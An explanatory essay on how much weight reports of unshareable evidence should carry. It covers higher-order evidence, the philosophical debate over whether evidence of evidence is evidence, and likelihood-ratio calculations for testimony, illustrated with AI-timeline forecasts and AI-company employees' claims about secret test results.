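# Reports of unshareable evidence and how much they should move others

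## What it means to report evidence that cannot be shared

A report of unshareable evidence is a public statement by someone who says they have good reasons for a claim but cannot or will not share them. Intelligence officers make such reports about sources they must protect, and mathematicians make them about theorems they feel sure of but have not yet proved. Philosophers have studied these reports mainly within the epistemology of disagreement, which asks how people should respond when others who seem equally able disagree with them. The reports have also become common in the debate over whether and how soon advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, where researchers, company staff and research institutes cite reasons they do not disclose.

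In December 2024, Kaj Sotala posted a question on the forum LessWrong, *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines*, asking why so many people there expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can do) within five years or less. Sotala had seen few real arguments. One common answer was to decline to explain but say one had thought about it a lot. A listener learns nothing about chips or training methods from that answer, only that someone with a particular background is willing to give it, and it is hard to know how much weight that deserves.

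### Two levels of evidence

First-order evidence, such as a test result or an argument, bears directly on the question in dispute. Higher-order evidence is evidence about what evidence exists, or about how well someone has judged it. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, shortens this to "evidence about evidence". The standard illustration, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is a pilot named Aisha. She correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The gauges are her first-order evidence about the fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether she can trust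 her arithmetic but not on how much fuel is in the tank.

Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition of higher-order evidence. In *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Chen and Worsnip reject two simple definitions before offering their own. The first counts any evidence for or against a claim about what one's evidence supports. This is too broad to pick out a distinctive kind of evidence, because even an ordinary opinion poll qualifies. A poll with the Democrats far ahead is also a reason to think that one's evidence favours the Democrats. The second definition requires higher-order evidence to have no bearing on the original question, which excludes cases like this one. Sherlock Holmes examines a murder scene with you and remarks that what you have both seen strongly supports the priest's guilt. Although he has not said that the priest did it, his remark is some evidence against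 the priest, because Holmes is very reliable about what evidence supports, and what the evidence supports is more often true than not.

By their own definition, evidence is higher-order with respect to a claim if it supports or counts against a second claim about the first one's standing (for example, that the evidence supports the first claim, or that a person's belief in it is irrational), and if it bears on the first claim through the second. A single remark can therefore be both higher-order and first-order evidence, about different claims. What Holmes says is higher-order evidence about the priest and first-order evidence about the state of the evidence.

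A report of unshareable evidence fits this pattern. When someone says they have grounds they cannot show for the claim that AGI will arrive within five years, they are giving ordinary testimony about what evidence they have, and it bears on AGI's arrival only through that evidence. The listener is in a worse position than in the Holmes case, where you saw the same room as Holmes and needed him only to interpret it. With unshareable evidence, you depend on the speaker both for the existence of the evidence and for its interpretation.

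### Peers and third parties

A listener is your peer on a question if they are about as well placed as you to judge it, and your superior if they are better placed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) puts this in terms of likelihood. If you have an 80% chance of answering correctly and your colleague has a 90% chance, your colleague is your superior on that question. If the chances are about equal, you are peers. Peers can differ in ability, background knowledge, evidence or time spent on the question, provided that the differences roughly cancel out.

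Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* starts from a strict case of peer disagreement, in which two people have met the same evidence and arguments and neither has any relevant consideration that the other lacks. Much of the philosophical debate concerns cases of that sort. A report of unshareable evidence doesn't fit this case, because the speaker claims to have evidence that the listener lacks. The two may still be peers in a looser sense. An engineer who has seen secret test results may be a worse judge of statistics than the outsider she is arguing with, and her extra evidence may offset that weakness.

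A third party is someone, such as a legislator or a funder, who must form a view or act but cannot judge the first-order evidence. An example in the same encyclopedia entry shows why this position is awkward. A doctor's colleagues are split between surgery and medication, and all agree that it is a close call. She can suspend judgment about which treatment is better, but she cannot avoid making a choice about her patient's treatment, because every day she deliberates is a day without surgery. A legislator who waits for better evidence about AI has likewise chosen to leave the law as it is for now.

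### The statement is public even when the evidence is hidden

A person who reports evidence that others cannot see, such as a test result, an argument or a feeling, may still have given them evidence, because they can observe the report itself. They can record what the speaker said and when, and consider the speaker's job and history. They can also count how often the speaker has said similar things before and compare those occasions with what happened afterwards. Similarly, a man whose dog barks at the back door cannot smell what the dog smells, but he knows whether it barks only at strangers or also at passing cats.

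Sotala also relied on statements without visible grounds when arguing against short timelines. The post cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, in which the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 23 years away on one phrasing of the question and 92 years away on another. It also cites a poll of 138 researchers at a 2024 workshop, where 16.6% chose five years or less and 37% chose twenty years or more. Poll results don't include the respondents' reasoning, but readers rightly treat them as evidence because they assume that published researchers have some grounds for their answers. One commenter on a forum is a far weaker sample than 2,778 researchers, and a self-selected one, but the comment is still some evidence. The gap between 23 and 92 years is a reason for caution about both, since it shows that a change of wording can greatly alter what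 people state without any change in what they know.

### Why evidence may be unshareable

People keep evidence to themselves for different reasons, and the reason largely settles whether anyone else could inspect it.

Some evidence is tacit, meaning that its holder uses it but cannot put it into words. A favourite example among philosophers is the chicken sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks into male and female but cannot say how. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, a number of people said that AGI now seemed close. Sotala observed that most of them offered no model to support this view, which simply felt right to them. Someone who has trained neural networks for ten years may well have good reason for such a feeling, because it draws on hundreds of small impressions. Neither that person nor anyone else can go through those impressions one by one, so outsiders can only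 examine the resulting judgments. One person who replied to Sotala defended intuition as a legitimate part of belief, but also made a claim that anyone could check, that most forecasts of AI progress had been too slow for about a decade.

Other evidence can be written down, but readers need long training to understand it. Another of Sotala's respondents, a former neuroscience researcher, argued that the gap between language models and human-level thinking was smaller than it looked, and cited as a qualification a research career spent using neural networks to understand human cognition. The same respondent admitted to being biased, "just like everyone else". In principle, anyone willing to spend years studying the textbooks and papers could check the grounds for the argument. A rival researcher might need only a few months of reading, but a legislator who has to vote next month doesn't have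 time, so the evidence can't in practice be shared with them.

Confidential evidence is easy to understand, but outsiders aren't allowed to see it. For example, an employee of an AI company may have seen how an unreleased model did on a dangerous-capability test and signed an agreement not to discuss the results. The results are in a file that someone else could read if the company allowed it, which makes this the easiest kind of hidden evidence to inspect.

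People can also choose to keep their evidence confidential. Nathan Helm-Burger, who had argued for several years that AGI would arrive in about 2027, conceded in a reply to Sotala that he fell into "the annoying category" of people who refuse to give their full details in public, though he had gone into more depth in private. He did publish some of his reasons, including an estimate that the human brain's computing power is around 10^15 operations a second, well below the figure in an influential forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. He also pointed to research suggesting that long-range connections in the brain carry less information than scientists had thought. Reports of hidden evidence often include some open evidence, and a listener can test the open part and use the result to help judge the rest.

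Finally, some evidence is dangerous to publish. An account of how AGI will soon arrive that is good enough to convince an expert may also tell the expert how to build it. The former neuroscientist wrote that "convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress", and would share details about episodic memory only by private message. Episodic memory is the ability to store and recall particular past events, which language models then largely lacked. A similar worry led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, to keep much of its research secret from 2018. Other people can inspect this kind of evidence, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, so it can be shown to only a few.

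In the neuroscientist's case, the respondent mentioned the idea only because working it out would not take a doctorate in computational neuroscience. If that is right, a competent reader could reconstruct the hidden evidence, and keeping it secret protects very little. The respondent had come to think that getting safety researchers to take short timelines seriously mattered more than hiding what other teams would soon discover.

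These reasons overlap, as they did for the neuroscientist, who cited both a specialist's training and a danger. Plenty of other evidence could be shared but hasn't been. Another respondent had a longer draft of the argument but called it messy and incomplete and had no time to finish it. The respondent offered a link to anyone who really wanted one, so the proper response is to ask for it.

### Van Inwagen and Lewis

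The idea entered the modern debate through Peter van Inwagen's *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, a lecture that appeared in print in 1996. Van Inwagen believed that free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, whom he considered extremely intelligent, rejected this view despite perfectly understanding every argument van Inwagen could give for it. Van Inwagen's best guess at how he could still be justified in his belief was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked, and that the insight was incommunicable, or at least that he did not know how to communicate it. He was inclined to explain his political beliefs in the same way. In a 2010 essay, which Whitaker (2020) quotes at length in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, he gave examples to suggest that some evidence cannot pass from one person to another. He sometimes knew that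 his wife was angry when nobody else did, and could not put into words how he knew. He also noted that mathematicians are often certain of a proposition before they can prove it. Since they often find the proof later, they probably had some sort of evidence all along.

Van Inwagen was explaining his own belief to himself. He had the insight, if it was one, and wanted to know whether he might rely on it. The listener is in Lewis's chair. Lewis had only van Inwagen's word, and he could have said exactly the same thing back. As Whitaker recounts, Richard Feldman pressed this against private insight in general: each party may have one, each knows that the other has one too, and neither can prefer his own merely because it happens to occur inside him. (Feldman's principle was that evidence of evidence is itself evidence.)

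Van Inwagen came to feel the difficulty himself. He disagreed with able philosophers on nearly every substantive question, and in 2010 he asked whether a lucky quirk of his brain made him right each time. If it was always the same quirk, he was claiming to have a better mind than everyone else, and if it was a different one each time, he was relying on an unlikely coincidence. For the same reason, someone who reports hidden evidence on one question is easier to believe than someone who reports it on every question.

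### What the listener has to find out

A listener weighing such a report has to judge whether the speaker has the evidence, how good it is, and what it supports. The neuroscientist's hidden details about memory in language models show why each needs its own answer. The offer of a private message gave at least some readers a way to learn whether the details existed. Even if they did, the method might still have failed when somebody built it. The respondent considered practical obstacles certain and allowed for unexpected theoretical ones. If the method was sound, it would support the claim that one weakness of language models was about to disappear. Concluding that AGI would arrive within five years requires several more premises, and concluding that humans would go extinct requires still more, which is why the respondent called extinction "a separate question". A listener who overlooks those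 premises can be right to trust the speaker and still believe something for which the speaker had no evidence.

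## When evidence that someone has evidence counts as evidence

When you learn that somebody has evidence for a claim, you seem to gain some evidence for it too, even if you never find out what theirs is. *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (Feldman, 2007) states this as a general principle: "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P". Feldman relies on it when he objects to private insights like van Inwagen's, arguing that a theist who learns that an atheist has one too gains some evidence for atheism.

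The principle has counterexamples. If it were true, it would explain why a report of unshareable evidence should move anyone, because the report is evidence that the speaker has evidence and so would also be evidence for the speaker's claim. The counterexamples show what a listener has to check before treating a report this way.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) had already defended a similar idea about experts. If you have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe something, then you have good reasons to believe it yourself. Hardwig believed that relativity physics was correct, although he could not read the articles that supported it and doubted that he ever could. He argued that if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

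However, Hardwig denied that second-hand reasons of this kind were evidence for the claim. He argued that finding out that an expert has evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the claim, and that a chain of people who rely on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence itself. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, replied that a layperson who hears an astrophysicist assert something about black holes should normally become more confident of it, and that this is enough to make the assertion evidence for that person. He allowed that Hardwig could still be right about the evidence that a whole community has. Suppose an AI company tests a model and an engineer tells a senator that the results were alarming. The senator has learned something about the model, but the total evidence about it is the same as when the test ended. Anyone adding up that evidence should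 count the test or the engineer's report of it, but not both.

### The black card

Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, gave a counterexample with a deck of cards. He counted one thing as evidence for another if it makes the other more probable. Someone draws a card at random from an ordinary deck, and John sees which card it is. You learn only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John has seen the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, and seeing that card would give him conclusive evidence that it is an ace. So you have evidence that John has evidence for an ace. Yet the chance of an ace is still 1/13, because two of the 26 black cards are aces, the same proportion as four of all 52.

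Your news that the card is black raised the chance of the ace of spades from 1/52 to 2/52. It also lowered the chance that the card is one of the other three aces from 3/52 to 2/52, since two of them are red. The overall chance of an ace therefore stayed at 4/52.

In this example the hidden evidence is specifically that the card is the ace of spades, whereas a person who reports unshareable evidence usually leaves listeners to guess what it is. Tal and Comesaña's *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* points out that this difference matters. Learning that the card is black doesn't make it likelier that John has seen an ace of any kind, so the example doesn't refute a principle about unspecified evidence. Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* gives a version that does refute it. John now sees the card only if it is the ace of spades, and he doesn't know about this rule.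 Learning that the card is black then doubles the chance that John has any evidence for an ace, but the chance of an ace is still 1/13.

### A condition under which the principle holds

In probability theory, a fact screens off a report from a claim if, once you know the fact, the report makes no difference to the claim's probability. For example, once you know exactly how cold it is, a thermometer reading doesn't help you predict whether the pond will freeze. Roche used a weaker condition, which requires only that the report not lower the claim's probability, either on the assumption that the speaker has the evidence or on the assumption that they lack it. When this condition holds, the report is evidence for the claim if it raises the probability that the speaker has evidence and their having evidence would raise the probability of the claim.

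The black card fails this test. If John has seen the ace of spades, the card is certainly an ace, and learning that it is black doesn't change that. If he hasn't, three of the 51 remaining cards are aces, so the chance of an ace is 3/51, or about 5.9%. Learning that the card is black then narrows the possibilities to 25 cards, of which only the ace of clubs is an ace, so the chance drops to 1/25, or 4%.

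In a later paper, Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, used a theorem by Tomoji Shogenji to explain why the condition works. Write R for the report, K for the speaker's having the evidence and C for the claim. With two of its terms combined, the theorem is:

```
Pr(C | R) − Pr(C) =
    (Pr(K | R) − Pr(K)) × (Pr(C | K) − Pr(C | not K))
  + Pr(K | R) × (Pr(C | K and R) − Pr(C | K))
  + Pr(not K | R) × (Pr(C | not K and R) − Pr(C | not K))
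```

The line beginning with Pr(K | R) − Pr(K) gives how much the claim's probability rises because the speaker is now more likely to have evidence. The two lines below it give the report's other effects on that probability, first if the speaker has the evidence and then if they don't. Under Roche's condition, neither of these can be negative, so they can't reduce the gain. For the black card, the gain is 1/52 × 16/17 = 4/221, the next line is zero, and the last is 25/26 × (1/25 − 3/51) = −4/221, which cancels the gain.

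Ordinary testimony usually counts as evidence. In Roche's example, your department head emails you that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow, and you then learn that John, a colleague you trust, is confident that it is at 3:30 today. The time may have changed, or the email may have had a typo. If John has strong evidence for 3:30, his confidence gives you no reason to doubt that time. If he doesn't, his confidence still slightly supports it, because when he believes something without strong evidence, his evidence usually falls just short of strong. You should therefore become more confident that the meeting is today, even though you don't know what John has seen or heard.

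### The search for a better principle

Feldman came to prefer a more cautious version, on which anyone who has evidence that somebody has evidence for a claim also has some evidence for that claim, though not necessarily the same evidence. Fitelson thought he could refute this too, with an example in which Jim knows only that the card is black and that John knows which card it is. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, replied that nothing could refute it. If Jim knows that the card is black, he also knows that it isn't the jack of hearts, and that fact taken alone raises the chance of an ace from 4/52 to 4/51. The same reasoning works for any two propositions a person wasn't already certain about, because whoever learns E also learns "E or P", which by itself supports P. The cautious version is therefore true, but it doesn't help a listener, who by this standard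 has some evidence for almost everything.

Tal and Comesaña then proposed a replacement, arguing that it matters whether evidence exists, not whether a particular person has it. If all the researchers on a question announced that they had found excellent evidence and then died before describing it, their announcement would still count. On the new principle, a sign that evidence exists supports the claim unless the sign is also a defeater, meaning that it cancels the support the existence of such evidence would otherwise give. The exception covers statements like "There is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it didn't."

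They also complained that Roche's condition was stricter than necessary. Suppose you learn that a card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs. The chance of an ace rises to one half, but the news fails Roche's condition, because if the card isn't the ace of spades it must be the jack. Roche accepted that his condition was sufficient but not necessary. A report that fails it may still be good evidence, and the listener has to compare the gain with the loss.

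The replacement soon met counterexamples of its own, though not all of them worked. In *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, Moretti took two unrelated propositions, that Aristotle used to snore and that there is a mouse in Moretti's house. Aristotle's snoring makes it more likely that both are true, and if both are true then there is a mouse. So the snoring is evidence for something that is evidence for the mouse, but it is plainly not evidence for the mouse. McCutcheon replied, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, that the principle requires evidence that there is some true evidence of a mouse, and the snoring doesn't make that any more likely. It supports one particular proposition that would be evidence of a mouse if it were true.

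Roche returned to the meeting example and gave John a stranger record. When John firmly believes something on strong evidence, he is right nine times in ten, but when he firmly believes something without strong evidence, he is always wrong. You start out 85% sure that the meeting is today, and you think there is a two-thirds chance that John has strong evidence that it is. You would be 90% sure of the meeting if you knew he had that evidence, and 75% sure if you knew he didn't. Then you learn that John firmly believes the meeting is today. The chance that he has strong evidence rises to nine tenths, yet your confidence in the meeting should fall to 81%, because there is still a one-in-ten chance that he lacks strong evidence, and in that case his belief is now certain to be wrong.

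McCutcheon denied that this refutes Tal and Comesaña either, since there can be evidence for the meeting that John doesn't have. That dispute matters little to someone weighing a report. The example shows that you can rightly become more confident that a speaker has good evidence and less confident that what they believe is true. This happens when the speaker's unfounded beliefs are much less likely to be true than a guess.

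McCutcheon's own counterexample does refute the replacement. A lottery machine draws one of five balls, v, w, x, y and z, with chances of 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8. The claim is that the ball is v or w, which has a chance of 1/4. You learn that the ball is w, x or y. This raises, from 3/8 to 1/2, the chance that some true proposition would make the claim at least two-thirds likely. (When the ball is v, w or x, the proposition that it is one of those three does this.) Nor is the news a defeater, since the claim's probability given both the news and the existence of that evidence is 1/2, twice its initial value. But the news alone leaves the probability at 1/4. Roche's condition is correct here, because if you already knew that such evidence existed, the claim's probability would be 2/3, and the news would lower it to 1/2.

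So the slogan that evidence of evidence is evidence is false as a universal rule, although Roche's version of it is a theorem. A report of hidden evidence supports a claim if it changes only the chance that the evidence exists. To decide whether to rely on the report, a listener should check whether the speaker has revealed anything else by speaking.

### What else a speaker reveals

A statement can affect whether it comes true. When Moretti used Roche's condition to defend expert testimony, he limited himself to mathematics and the natural sciences, because a leading economist who predicts a fall in share prices may cause one. Warnings about AI can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company's staff find a real danger in a model, and the government blocks its release because they report it. Their report then makes a catastrophe less likely than if they had found the same evidence and kept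 quiet. It is better to ask whether the report supports the claim that the model would be dangerous if released, because the government's response doesn't affect whether that claim is true.

The timing of an expert's assertion can also be informative. Moretti imagines an expert who publicly asserts a belief only after colleagues have challenged it with weak evidence. A listener who knows this habit, and already knows that the expert has good evidence, should become slightly less confident in the belief on hearing the assertion.

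A report of unshareable evidence can also suggest that the shareable evidence is weak. Suppose an engineer at an AI company says, "My worry rests wholly on things I cannot show." She gives her listeners reason to think she has hidden evidence, but she also implies that the evidence she could show, such as published test results and ordinary arguments, gave her little cause for worry. If those tests had found something alarming, she would presumably have pointed to them, since they would have persuaded far more people. As with the black card, her statement makes one kind of support for the claim more likely and other kinds less likely.

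To see how this can fail Roche's test, suppose the engineer's hidden evidence turns out to be nothing. Before she spoke, you could think that the shareable tests might show the model to be dangerous. Her report gives you some reason to think they don't, so you should be less worried than if you had known only that she had no hidden evidence. Even if her evidence is real, a danger that shows up only in secret results is less certain than one that also shows up in public ones.

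How much this matters depends on what the listener already knew. A researcher who has read all the published tests learns nothing about them from the word "wholly". A legislator who hasn't read them, and had assumed that engineers' worries rested partly on published results, learns a good deal. The legislator may rightly be less worried after hearing "My worry rests wholly on things I cannot show" than after hearing a plain "I am worried", but still more worried than if the engineer had said nothing.

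How much a report of unshareable evidence should move others also depends on whether the danger would produce other evidence that people could share. If a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, it would probably do unusually well on harmless laboratory problems too. A company can publish those scores, so the absence of high published scores would count against the claim. If the danger is a specific way to break into a power grid, almost anything that demonstrated it would also be unsafe to publish, so we would expect a lack of public evidence whether or not the danger is real. The same is true if the company forbids its staff to discuss any test, whether the results are good or bad. An employee then can't share anything she has seen, and listeners can't infer much about the results from her silence.

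Many speakers don't claim that all their evidence is unshareable. Helm-Burger kept back part of his case for AGI in about 2027 but published his estimate of the brain's computing power, so his refusal to share the rest didn't suggest that he had no other evidence. When a speaker leaves it unclear whether they have other evidence, a listener can ask about the results of tests the speaker is free to discuss. The answer is useful even if the listener gives the hidden evidence no weight.

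### What kind of evidence a report is

Philosophers disagree about how such evidence works. Chen and Worsnip think a reliable person's testimony is first-order evidence for what she says, much as a good thermometer's reading of minus five is first-order evidence that it is cold. A listener can also infer from the testimony that the speaker has evidence, but Chen and Worsnip think this inference adds no support for the claim beyond what the testimony already gave. On this view, an engineer who says that a model is dangerous and that she has reasons she can't show hasn't thereby given two separate pieces of evidence for the danger. Her mention of hidden reasons may still matter, because it can change how reliable a listener takes her to be on this question.

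In *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, Eder and Brössel describe a person's state of mind by the person's total evidence and reasoning commitments, which determine how strongly any given evidence would support any given claim for that person. Together these determine how confident the person is. An engineer could be 90% sure of a catastrophe because she has seen a frightening test result or because she finds modest results frightening, and a listener can't tell which from her confidence alone. To concentrate on the evidence, Eder and Brössel assume that the listener and the other person reason in the same way and that neither has false evidence. Those assumptions are useful for the theory, but a listener can't take them for granted in arguments about AI, where people who have read the same papers often reach very different conclusions.

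Even with those assumptions, learning that someone has evidence for a claim is not always a reason to believe it. In one of their examples, Ann has evidence that Ben will come to your party, but Ben has just rung you to cancel because his partner surprised him with concert tickets, so you know that Ann's evidence, though real, is misleading. In another, you know that Ann's evidence is the same evidence you already have. Similarly, an AI researcher who knows that a fault in the scoring software produced an alarming result can ignore an employee's hints about it, and one who has already seen the result through a leak should not count the hints as further evidence.

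Eder and Brössel therefore count something as evidence of evidence only if the other person's evidence is new to you and makes that person more confident of the claim than you are. They then separate a speaker who has all your evidence and more from one who lacks some of yours. Given their assumptions, if an engineer reasons as you do and knows everything you know as well as some secret results, you can adopt her confidence, because it is what yours would be if you saw those results. If you also know things that she doesn't, you have to combine the two bodies of evidence, and you can't do that exactly without knowing how they overlap. An outsider who has spent years studying how dangerous-capability tests go wrong is often in that position when hearing from an engineer who has seen one test.

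A report can also be a sign that your own evidence is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes evidence about a person's "evidential situation" in its definition of higher-order evidence, and Chen and Worsnip describe a simple way new information can weaken old evidence. You see a wall that looks red, then discover that a red light is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so. Now suppose a company has published ten reassuring tests of a model, and an employee reveals that it ran forty and chose which ones to publish. Even if she doesn't say, or doesn't know, what the other thirty found, listeners should rely less on the ten and move back towards what they would have thought without them.

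A single statement can play more than one of these roles. Hedden and Dorst (2022), in *(Almost) all evidence is higher-order evidence*, argue that, on standard assumptions, nearly all evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think. Chen and Worsnip, who define higher-order evidence more narrowly, also hold that the same fact can be both first-order and higher-order evidence about a single claim. Distinguishing the roles is still useful in practice because a speaker can be good in one and poor in another. An employee with bad judgment about risk may be right that the company has withheld thirty tests. Her opinion that the model is dangerous then deserves little weight, but her report is still a good reason to trust the published tests less.

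## How to calculate the weight of a report

Suppose an engineer at an AI company says that an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe, and that she has strong evidence she cannot share. The likelihood ratio of her report is the probability that she would make it if the claim is true, divided by the probability that she would make it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is no evidence either way, and a higher ratio favours the claim.

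A listener multiplies their odds by the ratio. Someone who gives the claim a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. If the report has a ratio of 3, their odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

### Four numbers

It is hard to guess the two probabilities in the ratio directly, because each depends both on what evidence exists and on how the speaker behaves. Four simpler numbers are easier to think about:

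- e is the probability that the speaker has strong evidence if the claim is true.
- d is the probability that she has strong evidence if the claim is false.
- h, the hit rate, is the probability that she makes the report when she has strong evidence.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the probability that she makes the report when she doesn't have strong evidence.

If the claim is true, the engineer might have strong evidence and report it, which has probability e × h. She might also lack strong evidence and make the report anyway, which has probability (1 − e) × f. The same reasoning applies if the claim is false, with d in place of e. So the ratio is:

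```
likelihood ratio = [e × h + (1 − e) × f] / [d × h + (1 − d) × f]
```

This assumes that, once we know whether she has the evidence, the truth of the claim makes no further difference to how likely she is to make the report.

The formula comes from the study of witnesses. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum, 2013) applies it to the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts court convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard. A factory worker named Pelser testified that he had seen Sacco at the scene from a window. The hit and false-alarm rates here are Pelser's. The value of e is 1, because Sacco must have been there if he shot the guard, and d is the chance that he was there if he didn't.

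Suppose, for illustration, that e = 0.6, d = 0.1, h = 0.8 and f = 0.05 for the engineer. If the claim is true, she makes her report with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a listener who started at 10% should move to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. A listener who started at 1% should move to about 4%, and one who started at 50% should move to 80%.

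In 10,000 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 1,000, which would produce 500 reports, and false in 9,000, which would produce 1,125. Of the 1,625 people making these reports, 1,200 would have strong evidence, so the listener should be about 74% sure that the engineer has it. But 720 of those 1,200 would have strong evidence for a false claim. The listener can therefore believe that the engineer is telling the truth about her evidence and still think that the catastrophe is unlikely.

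The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. This is what happens when f changes and the other three numbers stay the same:

| False-alarm rate (f) | Likelihood ratio | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 19% |
| 0.4 | 1.45 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10% |

When f equals h, the report has no weight, because the engineer is equally likely to make it whatever she has seen. Pelser's identification of Sacco may have been a report of this kind. A colleague testified that Pelser dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. If so, he could not have seen who was in the street, and he would have been equally likely to name Sacco whether or not Sacco was there.

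With no false alarms, h cancels out and the ratio is e/d, which is 6 in this example. Even a perfectly honest and careful speaker can't exceed that ratio, because the listener can learn from the bare report only that she has strong evidence, and people sometimes have strong evidence for things that are false. Character references for the engineer can therefore raise a listener from 10% to at most 40%. To go higher, the listener would need to learn something about the evidence itself.

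A report can also count against the claim if people with real evidence are less likely to speak than people without it. Suppose that only 5% of those who know of a dangerous technique mention it (h = 0.05), while 20% of those who know nothing hint that they do. The ratio is then about 0.6, and a prior probability of 10% falls to about 6%.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of e to d, but the weight of the report also depends on their sizes. Schum and Martin pointed out in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* that 0.40/0.10 and 0.04/0.01 are both 4, yet testimony about the rarer event needs a more credible witness. If the engineer's e and d were 0.06 and 0.01, the ceiling would still be 6, but her report would have a ratio of only 1.65, because strong evidence would be so rare that most reports would be false alarms.

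### What the numbers depend on

The value of e depends mostly on access. An engineer who runs the dangerous-capability tests would probably see signs of a real danger, and someone in sales probably wouldn't. The value also depends on the danger, since some would not show up in any existing test.

The value of d depends on how often good evidence misleads. If the tests are new and nobody has checked them against real outcomes, d may be high. A mistake counts toward d if a careful expert would also have made it, such as trusting a test with a hidden fault. If the engineer mistakes a modest result for a frightening one, she never had strong evidence, so her mistake counts toward f.

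The hit rate depends on whether people with evidence are free and willing to mention it. The false-alarm rate covers honest mistakes, exaggeration and lies, which need separate treatment. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, describes the ratio of false reports to correct ones, here f/h, as "a kind of lie factor", though the name is a little unfair to people who are merely wrong. Once e and d are fixed, the weight of a report depends only on f/h. A report from an engineer who speaks rarely, with h = 0.08 and f = 0.005, therefore has the same likelihood ratio of 4 as a report from one who speaks ten times as often both with and without evidence.

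Schum and Martin used a distinction from signal detection theory between how well a witness can tell whether something happened and how readily the witness reports it. They found that testimony from a poor observer who is very reluctant to testify can carry as much weight as testimony from a good observer who is eager to. For the same reason, a company that urges its staff to speak up at the first sign of trouble will probably raise both h and f. It will hear of more real dangers, but each report may deserve less weight.

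When far more people claim an important secret than could plausibly have one, the share who claim it is a fair estimate of f, the false-alarm rate. Suppose that one AI researcher in 1,000 knows a method that would soon produce AGI, that 80% of those who know would hint at it, and that 2% of the rest would hint at it too. Among 1,000 researchers, about 21 would hint, and on average fewer than one of them would know such a method. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, a given hint would have only about a 4% chance of coming from someone who knows one.

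Silence can also be evidence. With the original numbers, the engineer says nothing with probability 0.50 if the claim is true and 0.875 if it is false. The ratio is 0.57, so a listener who hears nothing should lower their probability for the claim from 10% to about 6%. Her silence is evidence only because she is well placed to know. If e and d were equal, as they might be for someone in sales, neither silence nor a report would be evidence about the claim.

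Silence is also strong evidence only if she would probably have spoken about a real problem. For the engineer who speaks a tenth as often, silence lowers the listener's probability only from 10% to 9.7%, although a report from her would still have a likelihood ratio of 4. So if a company's secrecy rules suppress true and false alarms in the same proportion, outsiders should take a warning from its staff as seriously as they would without the rules.

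Schum and Martin showed that a witness's silence, or an answer like "I don't remember", should sometimes change a listener's mind more than outright testimony would. Whether it should depends on what else the listener knows about the witness. If an engineer has publicly vouched for every model her company released and then declines to comment on the next one, her refusal may be stronger evidence than a vague warning from someone who always worries.

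### When the speaker's opinion is already known

Often the listener already knows the speaker's opinion. The engineer may have argued for a year that the model is dangerous before adding that she has evidence she can't show. Until then, her opinion might have rested entirely on published papers that the listener had also read. The report shows that it rests at least partly on evidence the listener lacks. That is a reason to take her opinion more seriously, but the report adds less than it would if the listener were hearing her opinion for the first time.

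Suppose that 90% of people in her position with strong evidence would hold her opinion, and so would 20% of those without it. Using those figures for h and f gives the opinion a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which raises the listener's probability from 10% to about 20%. She then makes her report, for which h and f keep their original values. If nobody makes such a report without holding the opinion, hearing both is equivalent to hearing the report alone. The combined ratio is therefore 4, and the listener should finish at 31%. Coming after the opinion, the report multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

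A listener who counts both the speaker's opinion and her report at full weight multiplies 2.3 by 4, gets 9.2, and finishes at about 51%, which is higher than the 40% that a perfectly honest speaker could justify. The listener has mistakenly counted the same hidden evidence twice, once as the likely source of her opinion and again as the subject of her report.

Schum dealt with a similar overlap between two witnesses. After Pelser, a man named Wade testified only that he had seen someone who "looked like" Sacco. A juror who fully believed Pelser would learn nothing from this, because if Sacco was there, so was someone who looked like him. Wade's testimony mattered only to the extent that Pelser might be wrong. Schum calculated how much value was "left over" for Wade, and we can do the same for the engineer. Once the listener knows her opinion, e has already risen from 0.6 to 0.87 and d from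 0.1 to 0.33, so being certain that she has strong evidence would multiply the odds by only 2.6 instead of 6.

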